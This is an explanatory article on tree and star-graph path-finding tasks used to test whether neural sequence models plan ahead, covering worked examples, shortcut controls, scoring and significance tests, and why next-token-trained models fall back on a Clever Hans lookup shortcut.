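# Tree search tasks as tests of planning in neural sequence models

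## What is a tree search task, and how does a sequence model read a tree?

A tree search task is a path-finding puzzle for a sequence model, which takes in a string of symbols and predicts what comes next, as the transformers behind current language models do. The model receives a tree as a list of connections, along with the tree's starting point and one of its end points, and must produce the route between the two. The connections near the starting point don't show which branch leads to the chosen end point, so a model that consistently gets the first step right must have used connections several steps further along. Researchers therefore use the task to test whether a model works out where its answer is going before it starts, or just continues from one symbol to the next.

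In graph theory, a tree consists of nodes and of edges that link them in pairs, without any loops. One node is the root. Every other node has exactly one parent, the neighbour one step closer to the root, and is a child of that parent. A node with no children is a leaf. Since there are no loops, exactly one route leads from the root to any given leaf, so each puzzle has one correct answer. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, also note that the training answers are the same whichever search algorithm produces them.

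### A star-shaped tree worked by hand

The simplest trees in this literature branch only at the root. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced them as path-star graphs, or star-shaped trees. Several unbranched arms of equal length run from the root, and each ends in a leaf. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives an example small enough to solve by hand, with node 4 as the root and node 7 as the target.

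```
      8 --- 2 --- 7   (target)
     /
    4 --- 9 --- 1 --- 3
     \
      5 --- 10 --- 6
```

Let d be the number of arms and m the number of edges from the root to a leaf. Here both are 3, so the tree has dm = 9 edges and dm + 1 = 10 nodes. The correct answer is 4 8 2 7.

The model never receives the drawing. It receives the nine edges as pairs of node labels, with the node nearer the root written first, in random order. After the edges come the root and the target. One of the 362,880 possible orders gives this input:

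```
1 3 | 4 5 | 2 7 | 10 6 | 4 8 | 9 1 | 5 10 | 8 2 | 4 9 | / 4 7 =
```

The bars separate edges, the slash introduces the question, and the equals sign marks the start of the answer. Only one of the four nodes in the answer requires a decision.

| Answer node | What settles it | Choice or forced |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | It is the root, which the question already names | Forced |
| 8 | Three edges leave node 4, and only the far ends of the arms distinguish them | Choice |
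| 2 | 8 2 is the only edge that starts at node 8 | Forced once 8 is in place |
| 7 | 2 7 is the only edge that starts at node 2, and the question names 7 as the target | Forced |

The model has to decide which node comes first, meaning the one next to the root on the route to the target (Frydenlund calls it the "leading node"). A model that picks one of the root's d neighbours at random is right with probability 1/d, so the chance level here is one in three. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) ask their models only for the first node, on the grounds that a model that has found it has in effect found the whole route.

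Two details of the construction prevent shortcuts. Researchers relabel the nodes for every tree, so memorizing labels doesn't help, since node 8 may be next to the root in one example and at the end of a wrong arm in the next. They also shuffle the list of edges. Frydenlund (2025) points out in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that if each arm's edges were listed together in order, a model could find the target and count back a fixed number of places to the arm's first node, without following any edges.

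### Down is hard, up is easy

To solve the example from the top, the solver starts at node 4, which has three outgoing edges: 4 8, 4 9 and 4 5. The arms have the same length and shape, so none of these edges shows which arm leads to the target. The solver has to follow the arms outward until one reaches 7.

Solving the same puzzle from the bottom up never requires a choice, because a node may have many children but never more than one parent. The target is 7, and the only edge with 7 in second place is 2 7, so the parent of 7 is 2. The only edge with 2 in second place is 8 2, so the parent of 2 is 8. The edge 4 8 confirms that 8 is a child of the root, so the first node after the root is 8.

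This procedure, which moves from the target up to the root one parent at a time, is called backward chaining. Xu and colleagues consider it the most efficient method because it takes m steps along a single arm. A search from the root that follows all arms at once also takes m steps, but it has to keep track of d arms at each step. A search that follows one arm to the end before trying another takes on the order of d × m steps in the worst case. With only two arms, however, a solver can also test one and infer the other by elimination.

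The task is difficult because of the order in which the answer must appear. Walking backward from the target is easy and yields 7, then 2, then 8, but the model has to write 4, 8, 2, 7. It needs the end of the backward walk before it can write 8, the first uncertain node of the answer. Using information about later steps of a route to choose an earlier one is called lookahead, and the task is designed to require it, provided the arms are long enough. With m = 2, the first uncertain node is the parent of the target, so a model can find it by locating the target in the list and copying its neighbour. Xu and colleagues leave such trees out of their tests.

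### From edge list to prediction

A sequence model reads its input as tokens, the units into which software splits it. In most of these experiments, each node label and each separator is one token. Bachmann and Nagarajan draw their labels from 100 possible values, so the models they train from scratch have a vocabulary of just over a hundred tokens. When they use GPT-2, an older language model already trained on ordinary text, they keep its original tokenizer.

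Given a string of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these single predictions. For the worked example,

P(4 8 2 7) = P(4) × P(8 | 4) × P(2 | 4 8) × P(7 | 4 8 2),

where every factor also depends on the edge list and the question. A model that has mastered everything except the choice at the root scores 1 × 1/3 × 1 × 1, so its accuracy on complete routes equals its accuracy on the first node.

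Training by next-token prediction adjusts the model to increase each factor in this product. It covers only the answer, because the edges are random and therefore unpredictable. During training, the model receives the correct earlier answer tokens as context, regardless of what it would have produced itself. This is called teacher forcing. For example, if the model puts most of its probability on 9 after the opening 4, but the correct token is 8, the training procedure penalises the error and then supplies 8 as context for the next prediction.

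At test time there is usually no such help. The model picks a token, which is added to the input, and then predicts the next token from the longer string. If it picks 9 first, it will follow the edges to 1 and 3 and produce a well-formed route to the wrong leaf. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue for distinguishing teacher forcing from generation because a model can fail in either. It may have learned to predict each token well but still get a long answer wrong because of its own rare mistakes, or it may never have learned to predict one of the tokens.

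How a model gets from input to prediction depends on its architecture. In a transformer, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. For each position, attention computes weights over other positions and uses them to mix those positions' contents. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to the vector and passes it on. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. One run from the input to the prediction of one token is called a forward pass.

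Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. The transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained has six layers, so it has six rounds of attention to connect edges before it must output a token. Planning within a forward pass, with nothing written down, is called latent planning. The alternative is a chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps as text before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so the model can build on it. The basic task leaves no room for such steps, because at most the root comes between the end of the question and the first node the model must choose.

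Most language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information from earlier positions but not from later ones. In the shuffled edge list above, the model can combine the two halves of the edge 2 7 only at the position of the 7. At that position it cannot yet use the fact that 8 is the parent of 2, because the edge 8 2 appears later in the list. In another shuffle, 8 2 could come first. Frydenlund observes in the 2025 paper that a decoder-only model must in effect learn two rules for linking a pair of neighbouring edges, one for each order in which they can appear.

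The position of the question matters for the same reason. If the root and target come after the edges, as in the example, the model has to process the whole list before it receives the target leaf. Frydenlund found that decoder-only models do better with the question first, and used that order in the 2025 experiments. Encoder-only transformers avoid both difficulties because every position can draw on all the others. Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained Mamba, which is not a transformer but a recurrent architecture that carries a running summary of the sequence from token to token.

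### Trees that branch at many nodes

The second main form of the task uses binary trees, in which a node has at most two children and forks can occur at any level. Brinkmann and colleagues generate random binary trees with 16 nodes, pick a random leaf as the target and shuffle the 15 edges. Their input ends with the target and then the root, so the model's first prediction is one step down from the root. They also give each node two different tokens, one for when it is the parent in an edge and one for when it is the child, which makes the two roles easier for the model to tell apart.

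A smaller tree of the same kind, with nine nodes, is enough to show the difference from a star:

```
            3
          /   \
         8     5
        / \     \
       1   6     2
          / \     \
         9   4     7
```

If the target is 4, the route is 3 8 6 4, and the model must choose a branch at nodes 3, 8 and 6. If the target is 7, it must choose only at the root, because the remaining steps follow single edges. On the route to 4, the target is three levels below node 3, two below node 8 and one below node 6, so one answer contains a hard choice, a moderate one and an easy one. In a star-shaped tree, the only choice is always m edges from the target. There is also no single chance level of 1/d, because the number of forks varies from route to route.

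Backward chaining works just as before. From 4 the parents are 6, then 8, then 3, and the forks never come into play.

### How the papers count

The main papers on star-shaped trees differ by one step in how they measure the length of an arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe the length in general as a number of edges, but in the trees they train on, an arm of length l has l − 1 nodes besides the root, and so l − 1 edges. Frydenlund includes the root in the count in both papers. Xu and colleagues count edges, so their "depth" is equal to m.

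| Paper | Symbols for arms and length | Example in the paper's terms | In terms of d and m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and Nagarajan | d, l | d = 2, l = 5 | d = 2, m = 4 (9 nodes) |
| Frydenlund, 2025 | D, M | D = 12, M = 5 | d = 12, m = 4 (49 nodes) |
| Xu and colleagues | k, m | k = 2, m = 6 | d = 2, m = 6 (13 nodes) |

A tree of "length 5" in Bachmann and Nagarajan is therefore one step shallower than a tree of "depth 5" in Xu and colleagues.

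### Where the tasks came from

An ancestor of both forms is a test of logical reasoning in plain English. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) generated small hierarchies of concepts, such as "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals", and asked language models to prove a statement about an individual by moving up the hierarchy and writing out each step. At many points in such a proof, more than one inference is valid. If Fae is a carnivore, then Fae is a mammal and is also not herbivorous, but only one of these conclusions may lead to the statement in question. GPT-3 and InstructGPT were good at making single valid inferences and much worse at picking the useful one. This is the problem of the fork, but here the models could write out their steps, and knowledge of real cats and mammals could help them.

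In 2023, researchers interested in AI safety took up path-finding to learn what a search looks like inside a neural network, partly out of concern that a trained network might come to run its own searches for goals its makers did not intend. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023) set out to train small transformers on mazes, written as lists of connections between grid squares. Their first mazes had no loops, which made them trees. Because a wrong turn in such a maze can be corrected only by doubling back, they expected to find some representation of future positions in the network at every fork. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, a short hackathon report, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) trained six-layer transformers on 16-node trees and on graphs with several possible routes, and saw attention patterns that appeared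 to step backward from the goal.

Sheshadri and Levoso later wrote the binary-tree paper with Brinkmann, and it appeared in early 2024. Bachmann and Nagarajan's paper came out at nearly the same time, but it grew out of a separate debate over whether a model trained only to predict the next token can learn to plan. They wanted the smallest task that requires lookahead, and settled on the star. Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer produced the complete correct route in 99.7% of unseen binary trees, but models with standard next-token training did no better than chance on stars with a single fork.

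## What would show that a model planned rather than matched patterns?

A near-perfect score on a tree search task is evidence of planning only if the model had no simpler way to reach the answer. In these tasks, a model plans if its first step depends on how that step connects to a distant target, and matches patterns if a nearby or memorised cue is enough to produce the step.

In the star worked by hand above, the arms are 4 8 2 7, 4 9 1 3 and 4 5 10 6, and the target is 7. Swapping the labels 7 and 3 replaces 2 7 and 1 3 in the list with 2 3 and 1 7. The question still names 4 and 7, and nothing within two edges of the root has changed, but the correct first node is now 9 instead of 8. A model that plans will switch its answer to 9, but one that relies on the nodes near the root has no information that would make it switch.

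This is a minimal notion of planning. It doesn't specify how the model makes the connection, so it includes both backward chaining and a search that follows every arm outward from the root.

### A formal account of pattern matching

People often say a model is "pattern matching" only after it has failed, which makes the claim hard to test. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines the term from the training data alone, before any model is tested. Suppose a task has three input symbols and one output. A hidden rule combines the first two symbols into an intermediate result, then combines that result with the third symbol. If "A B" and "C D" give the same output in the training data whenever the same third symbol follows, the two fragments are functionally equivalent. A learner that has seen "A B Y" can then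 answer "C D Y" by substitution, without knowing the hidden rule.

Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they appear in at least k shared contexts in the data and give the same output in every one. The coverage of a training set is everything that can be reached from the training examples by repeatedly swapping equivalent fragments. On this account, pattern matching is generalisation within the coverage.

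Chang and colleagues tested the definition's predictions on small transformers trained on random lookup tables with 50 symbols. Accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance, about one in 50, through 50,000 passes over the training data. Inside the coverage, the model learned inputs with many shared contexts much sooner than inputs with few. They also proved that a learner of this kind needs on the order of n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) examples to master a two-step task with n symbols, ignoring logarithmic factors. They measured an exponent of 2.26, which means that doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as much data. The exponent barely changed when they increased the model from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

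Chang and colleagues' definition can be applied to shuffled edge lists, although they did not train on them. Substitution needs pairs of training inputs that differ in only one fragment. Such pairs almost never occur when the labels and edge order are random, so a new tree almost always lies outside the coverage. A pure pattern matcher should therefore score at chance on a new tree, and a model that does better must be using something else. It might reuse a single operation at several steps, a possibility that Chang and colleagues list but deliberately ruled out in their own tests by using random tables. Backward chaining works this way, since every step is the same search for a parent.

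Success on inputs outside the coverage is still not enough to show planning. A rule such as "copy the label printed next to the target" works with any labels, including combinations the model has never seen, and involves no lookahead. The formal account rules out memorised substitutions but not shallow rules that generalise. Excluding those depends on how researchers build the trees.

### Shortcuts the design blocks, and two it can let through

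| Control | What a model could do without it |
|---|---|
| New random labels for every tree | Learn that certain labels usually lie on the route |
| Shuffled edges | Read the answer off its place in the list |
| Arms of equal length and shape | Favour a longer arm, or discard arms that end early |
| Target drawn at random from the leaves | Favour whichever arm usually wins |
| Separate training and test trees | Recall a stored answer |

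Equal arms prevent a model from finding the correct path just by ruling out short dead ends. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues measure a graph's difficulty by its lookahead, the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong path, whichever is smaller. If the target is five edges away but every wrong path stops after one, the lookahead is 1, because a model can discard the dead ends without locating the target. In a star with equal arms of length m, the lookahead is m. When they generated random graphs without special precautions, the lookahead was mostly 1 or 2, so a high average score on such graphs would be weak evidence of deep search. They also built a "balanced" set in which every lookahead was equally common and simple heuristics did not help.

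*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) uses the star graph because its single fork isolates lookahead, and notes that stars can be combined to form any graph with junctions.

To keep test trees out of the training data, Xu and colleagues generate the validation and test sets first, then discard and replace any training example that matches an example in either set. Bachmann and Nagarajan also give the training and test trees the same number and length of arms, so a model's failure on their test can't be explained by the test trees being larger than the training trees.

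Two shortcuts mentioned earlier can survive all this. One is copying the target's neighbour, which works if the arms have only two edges, as in a star with arms 4 8 7 and 4 9 3:

```
8 7 | 4 9 | 9 3 | 4 8 | / 4 7 =
```

The answer, 8, stands right beside the 7. With three edges per arm, the same trick produces a node one step too far down.

The other is counting back a fixed distance from the target, which works if whole arms are intact in the list. Frydenlund tested models on lists of this kind, in which only the order of the arms is random. For the ten-node star, one such list is:

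```
4 5 | 5 10 | 10 6 | 4 8 | 8 2 | 2 7 | 4 9 | 9 1 | 1 3 | / 4 7 =
```

Counting the bars as tokens, the 8 in the edge 4 8 is six tokens before the 7 in 2 7. If the target were 3, the answer 9 would also be six tokens back, and the same goes for 6 and 5. For arms of length m, the distance is 3(m − 1) tokens, so one jump of fixed length solves the puzzle for any given arm length. With the question placed before the edges, Frydenlund's decoder-only models learned the version with intact arms in all 11 training runs, for every number of arms from two to five, but no run succeeded when the edges were shuffled individually. A reader therefore needs to know how the list was shuffled to judge whether a perfect score on "the star task" is evidence of planning.

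### Why memorising cannot work

Frydenlund also counts the possible puzzles. A star has dm + 1 nodes, so with |V| labels to choose from, the number of combinations of tree and target is

Z = d × |V|! / (|V| − dm − 1)!

For 100 labels, two arms and four edges per arm, the formula gives 2 × 100 × 99 × … × 92, or about 1.4 × 10^18 possible puzzles. Bachmann and Nagarajan train on 200,000 examples, roughly one for every seven trillion possibilities. The formula counts each puzzle twice, since swapping the two arms gives the same tree, but leaves out the 40,320 orders in which the eight edges can appear. Correcting for both gives about 2.8 × 10^22 different token strings as inputs.

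Models sometimes memorise their training set. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models fitted their training examples perfectly but still guessed on new trees. Brinkmann and colleagues' formula gives about 2 × 10^20 labelled binary trees with 16 nodes. Their training set had only 150,000, so their model's success on unseen trees can't come from stored answers.

The argument depends on a large supply of labels. In the 2025 experiments, Frydenlund used only as many labels as the tree had nodes, which gives Z = 725,760 combinations for the nine-node star. Each model trained on 100 million samples, so it saw every combination more than a hundred times on average, usually with the edges in a different order. Models with standard training still failed. The large number of possible trees is a good reason to trust the successes, but it can't fully explain the failures.

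### Four ways to keep score

Exact match is the strictest measure because the model gets credit only if every node of its route is correct. It is nearly the same as first-node accuracy on a star, but not on a binary tree. A model that picks the right branch 90% of the time at each of three forks gets the whole route right only 73% of the time, if its errors are independent. The exact-match score does not show at which forks the errors occurred.

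Both measures describe one trained model. Frydenlund trains the same model many times from different random starting points and reports the share of runs that reach at least 95% accuracy, because runs tend either to learn the task or to stay at chance. In one setting with four arms, one run in 11 succeeded. If the other ten stayed at chance (25%), the average would be about 32%, which no run scored. The 2025 paper adds a looser count of runs that beat chance by more than ten percentage points, which includes models that were still learning when training stopped.

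Accuracy also means different things for different numbers of arms. Xu and colleagues therefore convert it to a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

Skill rescales accuracy so that guessing among the root's neighbours gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. An accuracy of 0.7 gives a skill of (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.40 with two arms, but (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.67 with ten. Skill can be read as the share of questions a model answers correctly without guessing, if it guesses on all the others.

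Skill can be negative, down to −1/(d − 1) for a model that is always wrong. Even chance-level accuracy, 1/d, requires some pattern matching, because the model must have learned to name one of the root's neighbours and not just any label in the tree. With ten arms, Xu and colleagues' small transformer didn't reach chance level, and its skill stayed slightly below zero.

### When is a score better than luck?

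A skill of 0.1 might be a weak ability or a lucky streak. Xu and colleagues separate the two with a binomial test. If a model only guesses, the probability that it gets at least c of N test items right is

P(X ≥ c) = Σ C(N, i) × (1/d)^i × (1 − 1/d)^(N − i), summed from i = c to N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. They reject guessing if this probability is at most 0.00001. A model has latent planning capacity at depth m if it passes with at least one of five numbers of arms: 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. Even with five attempts, a guessing model would pass at a given depth no more than once in 20,000 times.

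The score needed to pass depends heavily on the size of the test set. Xu and colleagues used 2,048 items for their own transformer and for Qwen, a family of models with publicly available weights. To save money, they used only 100 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Working through the formula gives these thresholds:

| Arms | Test items | Correct answers needed | Accuracy | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
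| 2 | 100 | 72 | 0.720 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 1,121 | 0.547 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 100 | 26 | 0.260 | 0.178 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 266 | 0.130 | 0.033 |

So an accuracy of 0.7 with two arms would fail on 100 items and pass easily on 2,048. This difference affects at least one published result. With ten arms of six edges and no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 had a skill of 0.17, or 25 correct answers out of 100, one short of the threshold. On the larger test set, the same skill would have been five times what was needed to pass. A verdict of "no capacity" is therefore weaker evidence about the GPT models than about Qwen.

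A model can pass with 13% accuracy on 2,048 items with ten arms, so passing may show only slight ability and doesn't establish reliability. The test also guards only against luck, so a model with a working shortcut would pass as easily as one that plans, and only the design of the trees can prevent that.

### What the answers alone cannot settle

Even when a task has no shortcuts, a correct answer doesn't show how the model found it. Xu and colleagues' small transformer scored perfectly on three-edge stars with two, three, four and five arms. They measured how much of its attention to the edge list fell on the route between target and root. If attention were spread evenly, the share would be 1/d, where d is the number of arms. With three or more arms the share was well above that, as expected if the model was using backward chaining. With two arms it was 0.50, the same as an even split, although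 the model still scored perfectly. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model was checking one arm and inferring the other by elimination.

Models can more easily combine methods on binary trees. Brinkmann and colleagues found that their transformer used backward chaining, but also a heuristic that raises the probability of children that are not leaves. If the target is still several steps away, a child that is a leaf must be a dead end, so the heuristic often helps. Both methods contribute to the model's 99.7% accuracy.

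Wrong answers can be just as ambiguous. When Xu and colleagues tested one fine-tuned Qwen model on arms longer than those it had trained on, 95% of its errors were nodes further along the correct arm. First-node accuracy counts these as plain failures, although the model had evidently found the right arm. (Bachmann and Nagarajan's test for the Clever Hans shortcut, which supplies a random first node and checks whether the model follows it, is another way to get more out of behaviour.)

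Researchers therefore also look inside the network, with methods that differ in how much they can prove. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some fact, such as the parent of a node, from the network's internal activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not be using it. Activation patching tests for use: researchers replace the activations of one component with those from a different input and see whether the prediction changes. Causal scrubbing tests a specific hypothesis about what a component represents. If a component is supposed to hold the target's grandparent, then activations from another tree with the same grandparent should do equally well. Brinkmann and colleagues score the result as

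(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where L is the prediction error of the altered model, of a model that treats all tokens as equally likely, and of the original model. A value near 1 means that the swap did almost no harm, which supports the hypothesis.

This kind of explanation needs a control, because a flexible enough method might find an algorithm in any network. Saparov and colleagues also ran their analysis on an untrained network and found their proposed search algorithm only in the trained ones.

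Some researchers include internal evidence in their definition of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of Qwen models on ordinary text, requires an internal representation that causes a particular later word and also shapes the words before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first choose "an" over "a". Tree search fits this definition awkwardly because the target is given in the question, so the model doesn't have to come up with one. It has to work out the chain of nodes in between, which is what probes and interventions on trees look for. These methods require access to the network's activations. Xu and colleagues could reach GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 only through OpenAI's interface, so the evidence for those models is behavioural.

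## Why do models trained to predict the next token fail on a star-shaped tree?

The star-shaped tree is known in this literature for a negative result by Bachmann and Nagarajan. They trained three models on it with ordinary next-token prediction, and all three ended up guessing which arm led to the target, even on a nine-node tree with two arms. The researchers attributed the failure to teacher forcing. The model receives the correct earlier nodes of the answer during training, so it can predict most of the answer without working out where the route goes, and the rest is too little to learn from.

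### Two complaints about next-token prediction

The older criticism of next-token predictors is that their errors accumulate. If a model picks a wrong token 1% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, the probability that it produces an answer of L tokens without an error is 0.99^L. For 200 tokens this is about 0.13, so roughly 87% of the answers contain an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the snowballing failure.

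Defenders of next-token prediction cite the chain rule of probability, which splits P(4 8 2 7) into four factors, one per token. The rule holds for any distribution over sequences, so for every task, some next-token predictor performs it perfectly.

Bachmann and Nagarajan think both arguments miss something. The snowballing argument applies to a model that has learned to predict each token well but makes mistakes while carrying out its plan. A program wrapped around such a model could catch a mistake, back up and try again. The chain rule guarantees that a good predictor exists, but not that training will find it. They argue that on some tasks training never finds it, and the model is badly wrong about a particular token on new examples of exactly the kind it trained on. They add that no wrapper can get a plan out of such a model. This is a little too strong for a star, since a wrapper that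 rejected every route to a wrong leaf would succeed after d attempts on average, though the wrapper would then be doing the search.

The two complaints lead to different predictions about star-shaped trees. If snowballing were the problem, a model with a 1% error rate per node would get 96% of routes right on arms of four edges and 83% on arms of 19. In the experiments, accuracy on stars with two arms was 48% to 50% at both lengths. Nearly all the errors came at the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, their small transformer completed the route almost every time, even on arms about 40 nodes long.

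### How the shortcut uses up the training signal

Take the ten-node star again, with root 4, target 7 and the answer 4 8 2 7:

```
1 3 | 4 5 | 2 7 | 10 6 | 4 8 | 9 1 | 5 10 | 8 2 | 4 9 | / 4 7 =
```

When the model has to predict the 2, teacher forcing has already supplied 4 8. The model can search the list for the edge that starts with 8, find 8 2, and output 2. It can then predict the last node, 7, by finding the edge 2 7. Neither lookup uses the target. Lookups like these are also easy for transformers, which readily form attention patterns called induction heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and reproduce what came after it.

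Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The horse stopped tapping when its trainer gave an involuntary cue, and it got the answers wrong when the trainer was away. In teacher forcing, the correct earlier nodes serve as the model's cue.

More data would not remove the Clever Hans shortcut, which fits an infinite training set as well as a small one. The shortcut links one part of the answer to the next, so it breaks down as soon as the model has to produce the earlier part itself, even on the kind of question it was trained on. The shortcuts that researchers usually find in language models link the question to the answer and break down when the questions change. For example, a model might learn to guess the first digits of a product from the first digits of the two factors, a shortcut that could break down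 on longer numbers.

Predicting the later nodes could teach the model to work backward from the target, but seeing the earlier nodes during training removes the need to. In the answer, 2 is one step up from the target, 7, and 8 is two steps up. If the model had to predict 2 without seeing 8, it would need to learn the step from 7 to its parent, and it would then need only one more step of the same kind to reach 8. When the model sees 8, it can predict 2 by looking up the node below 8, so training no longer rewards learning the step up from 7.

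A model that has perfected the shortcut and guesses among three arms gives the correct first node a probability of 1/3, so its loss on that token is −ln(1/3), or about 1.10. Its loss on the other nodes is almost zero, so nearly all the loss left to reduce comes from one token in each answer. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in terms of gradients, the values the training procedure uses to adjust each weight. Networks tend to learn simple predictive features first, and once those fit the data, the gradients that could have built more complex features vanish.

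### Learning the first node by itself

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the first node the "Indecipherable Token". To predict it from the question alone, a model has to carry out several operations in a row, but training gives feedback only on the final result.

They suggest thinking of the candidates for each operation as variations on a rule that finds a label in the list and copies the token k places to its left. In the list above, where the label is second in its edge, the right choice is k = 1, and two such steps lead from 7 to 2 and then to 8. If the model gets the second step right but uses k = 3 for the first, it goes from 7 to 5 and then to 5's parent, 4, which is the root. If it gets the first step right but uses k = 3 for the second, it goes from 7 to 2 and then to 10. Both answers are wrong, and the feedback doesn't indicate that half of each procedure was correct. A different shuffle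 would also change the wrong answers, so there is no consistent near miss to build on.

Proposition 3 of the paper generalises this. Let C be a set of candidate operations with discrete outputs, and suppose that

- the task requires a chain of l operations from C, and
- changing any one of them completely changes the opening tokens of the answer.

If those opening tokens are the only supervision, learning the task takes time at least on the order of |C|^l, because the learner has to try whole chains of operations. With feedback after every operation, it could learn each operation separately, in about |C| × l trials. The table shows the difference for ten candidates. Finding the first node takes m − 1 steps back from the target.

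| Edges per arm (m) | Backward steps | Trials with feedback on every step | Trials with feedback on the first node only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 8 | 80 | 100 million |
| 19 | 18 | 180 | 10^18 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan say they have no formal proof, and they list several conditions under which learning would not take so many trials. Pretraining may already have taught the model path-finding, or the operation it needs. The arms may be short enough for the search to be manageable. The most important condition for stars is that every step of backward chaining is the same operation, so a learner predisposed to repeat one operation would need only |C| trials, or ten in the example, however long the arms were. They also note that a transformer can solve the task by combining steps in parallel, in which case it needn't learn a sequence of operations.

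Another exception is memorising the shuffle. For each order of the edges, a model could store the position in the list where the first node appears, then read off the label there. This is possible once the training set is about as large as the number of orders. The nine-node tree has 40,320 orders, so 200,000 examples cover each one about five times. The models could have memorised the orders for the smallest tree, but they still scored 50%.

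*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument more formal by proving that once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the correct route is at least as hard as learning parity, which means telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit reverses the answer, so a method that uses all but one of the bits does no better than guessing. Gradient-based training is known to be bad at learning parity, and researchers conjecture that the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the string.

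Both arguments concern how fast the difficulty grows, and neither explains why models already fail at m = 4. A thousand combinations is not many for a training run that covers 200,000 examples hundreds of times, so the real set of candidates would have to be much larger than ten to explain the failure. A tree one step shorter does seem learnable, since Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer that solves stars with m = 3.

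In one setting, models do learn the first node from first-node feedback alone. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a single fixed star with thousands of arms, and had the model memorise its edges in its weights instead of reading them from the input. Given a leaf, the model had to name the first node of that leaf's arm. On trees of up to 50,000 nodes, it reached up to 100% accuracy on leaves whose routes it had never seen. The model had arranged its internal vectors so that nodes on the same arm lay close together, which turned a long chain of lookups into one comparison. The exponential difficulty therefore applies to a learner that has to chain lookups, and a model can sometimes avoid chaining them. A model can't store such an arrangement in advance in the original task, because every example brings a new tree with new labels.

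### The experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two transformers, GPT-Mini and GPT-2 large, and one recurrent model, Mamba, so a failure shared by all three would be hard to attribute to the transformer architecture. They trained GPT-Mini and Mamba, which have 12 layers each, from scratch, and used a pretrained GPT-2 large, which has 36. Each model trained on 200,000 examples with 100 possible labels.

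The models trained from scratch made up to 500 passes over the data. The runs were this long to allow time for grokking, an effect in which networks occasionally start to generalise long after they have fitted their training set. GPT-2 large usually fitted the training data after about ten passes.

The results for GPT-2 large, in per cent, put the main test next to the follow-up experiments:

| Tree | Chance level | Standard training | Follows a random first node | Trained on the first node only | Answer reversed | Teacherless |
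|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2, m = 4 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| d = 2, m = 19 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| d = 5, m = 4 | 20 | 19.4 | 100 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| d = 10, m = 4 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| d = 20, m = 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With standard training, GPT-Mini and Mamba had accuracies just as close to 1/d on trees with d = 2, 5 and 10 arms. On the smallest tree, GPT-Mini scored 49.8% and Mamba scored 48.5%.

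To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the first node after the root with a random neighbour of the root and let the model continue. In the example above, the answer could then start with 4 9 although the target is 7. A model using the shortcut should continue with 1 and 3. With five arms, the random neighbour is on the wrong arm four times out of five, and all three models followed the given arm in at least 99.5% of cases. Across all trees with ten arms or fewer, the lowest figure was 95.9%, for Mamba.

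This confirms that the models learned the lookup. It is weaker evidence that they learned nothing else, because a model that could plan might do the same once it was on the wrong arm, where the only edge leading away from 9 goes to 1. The evidence against planning is their accuracy on the first node, which was close to 1/d.

Trees with twenty arms were an exception. None of the models followed the random neighbour on them, and Bachmann and Nagarajan report that all of them struggled even to fit the training data. GPT-Mini and Mamba also scored 0.0% on these trees when the answer was reversed, which removes the need for lookahead, so a lack of lookahead doesn't explain their failure. The figures for GPT-2 large are also hard to reconcile. It got 3.5% of complete routes right, where guessing the arm gives 5%, so it must have been following arms most of the time, yet it scored zero on the test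 of whether it follows them.

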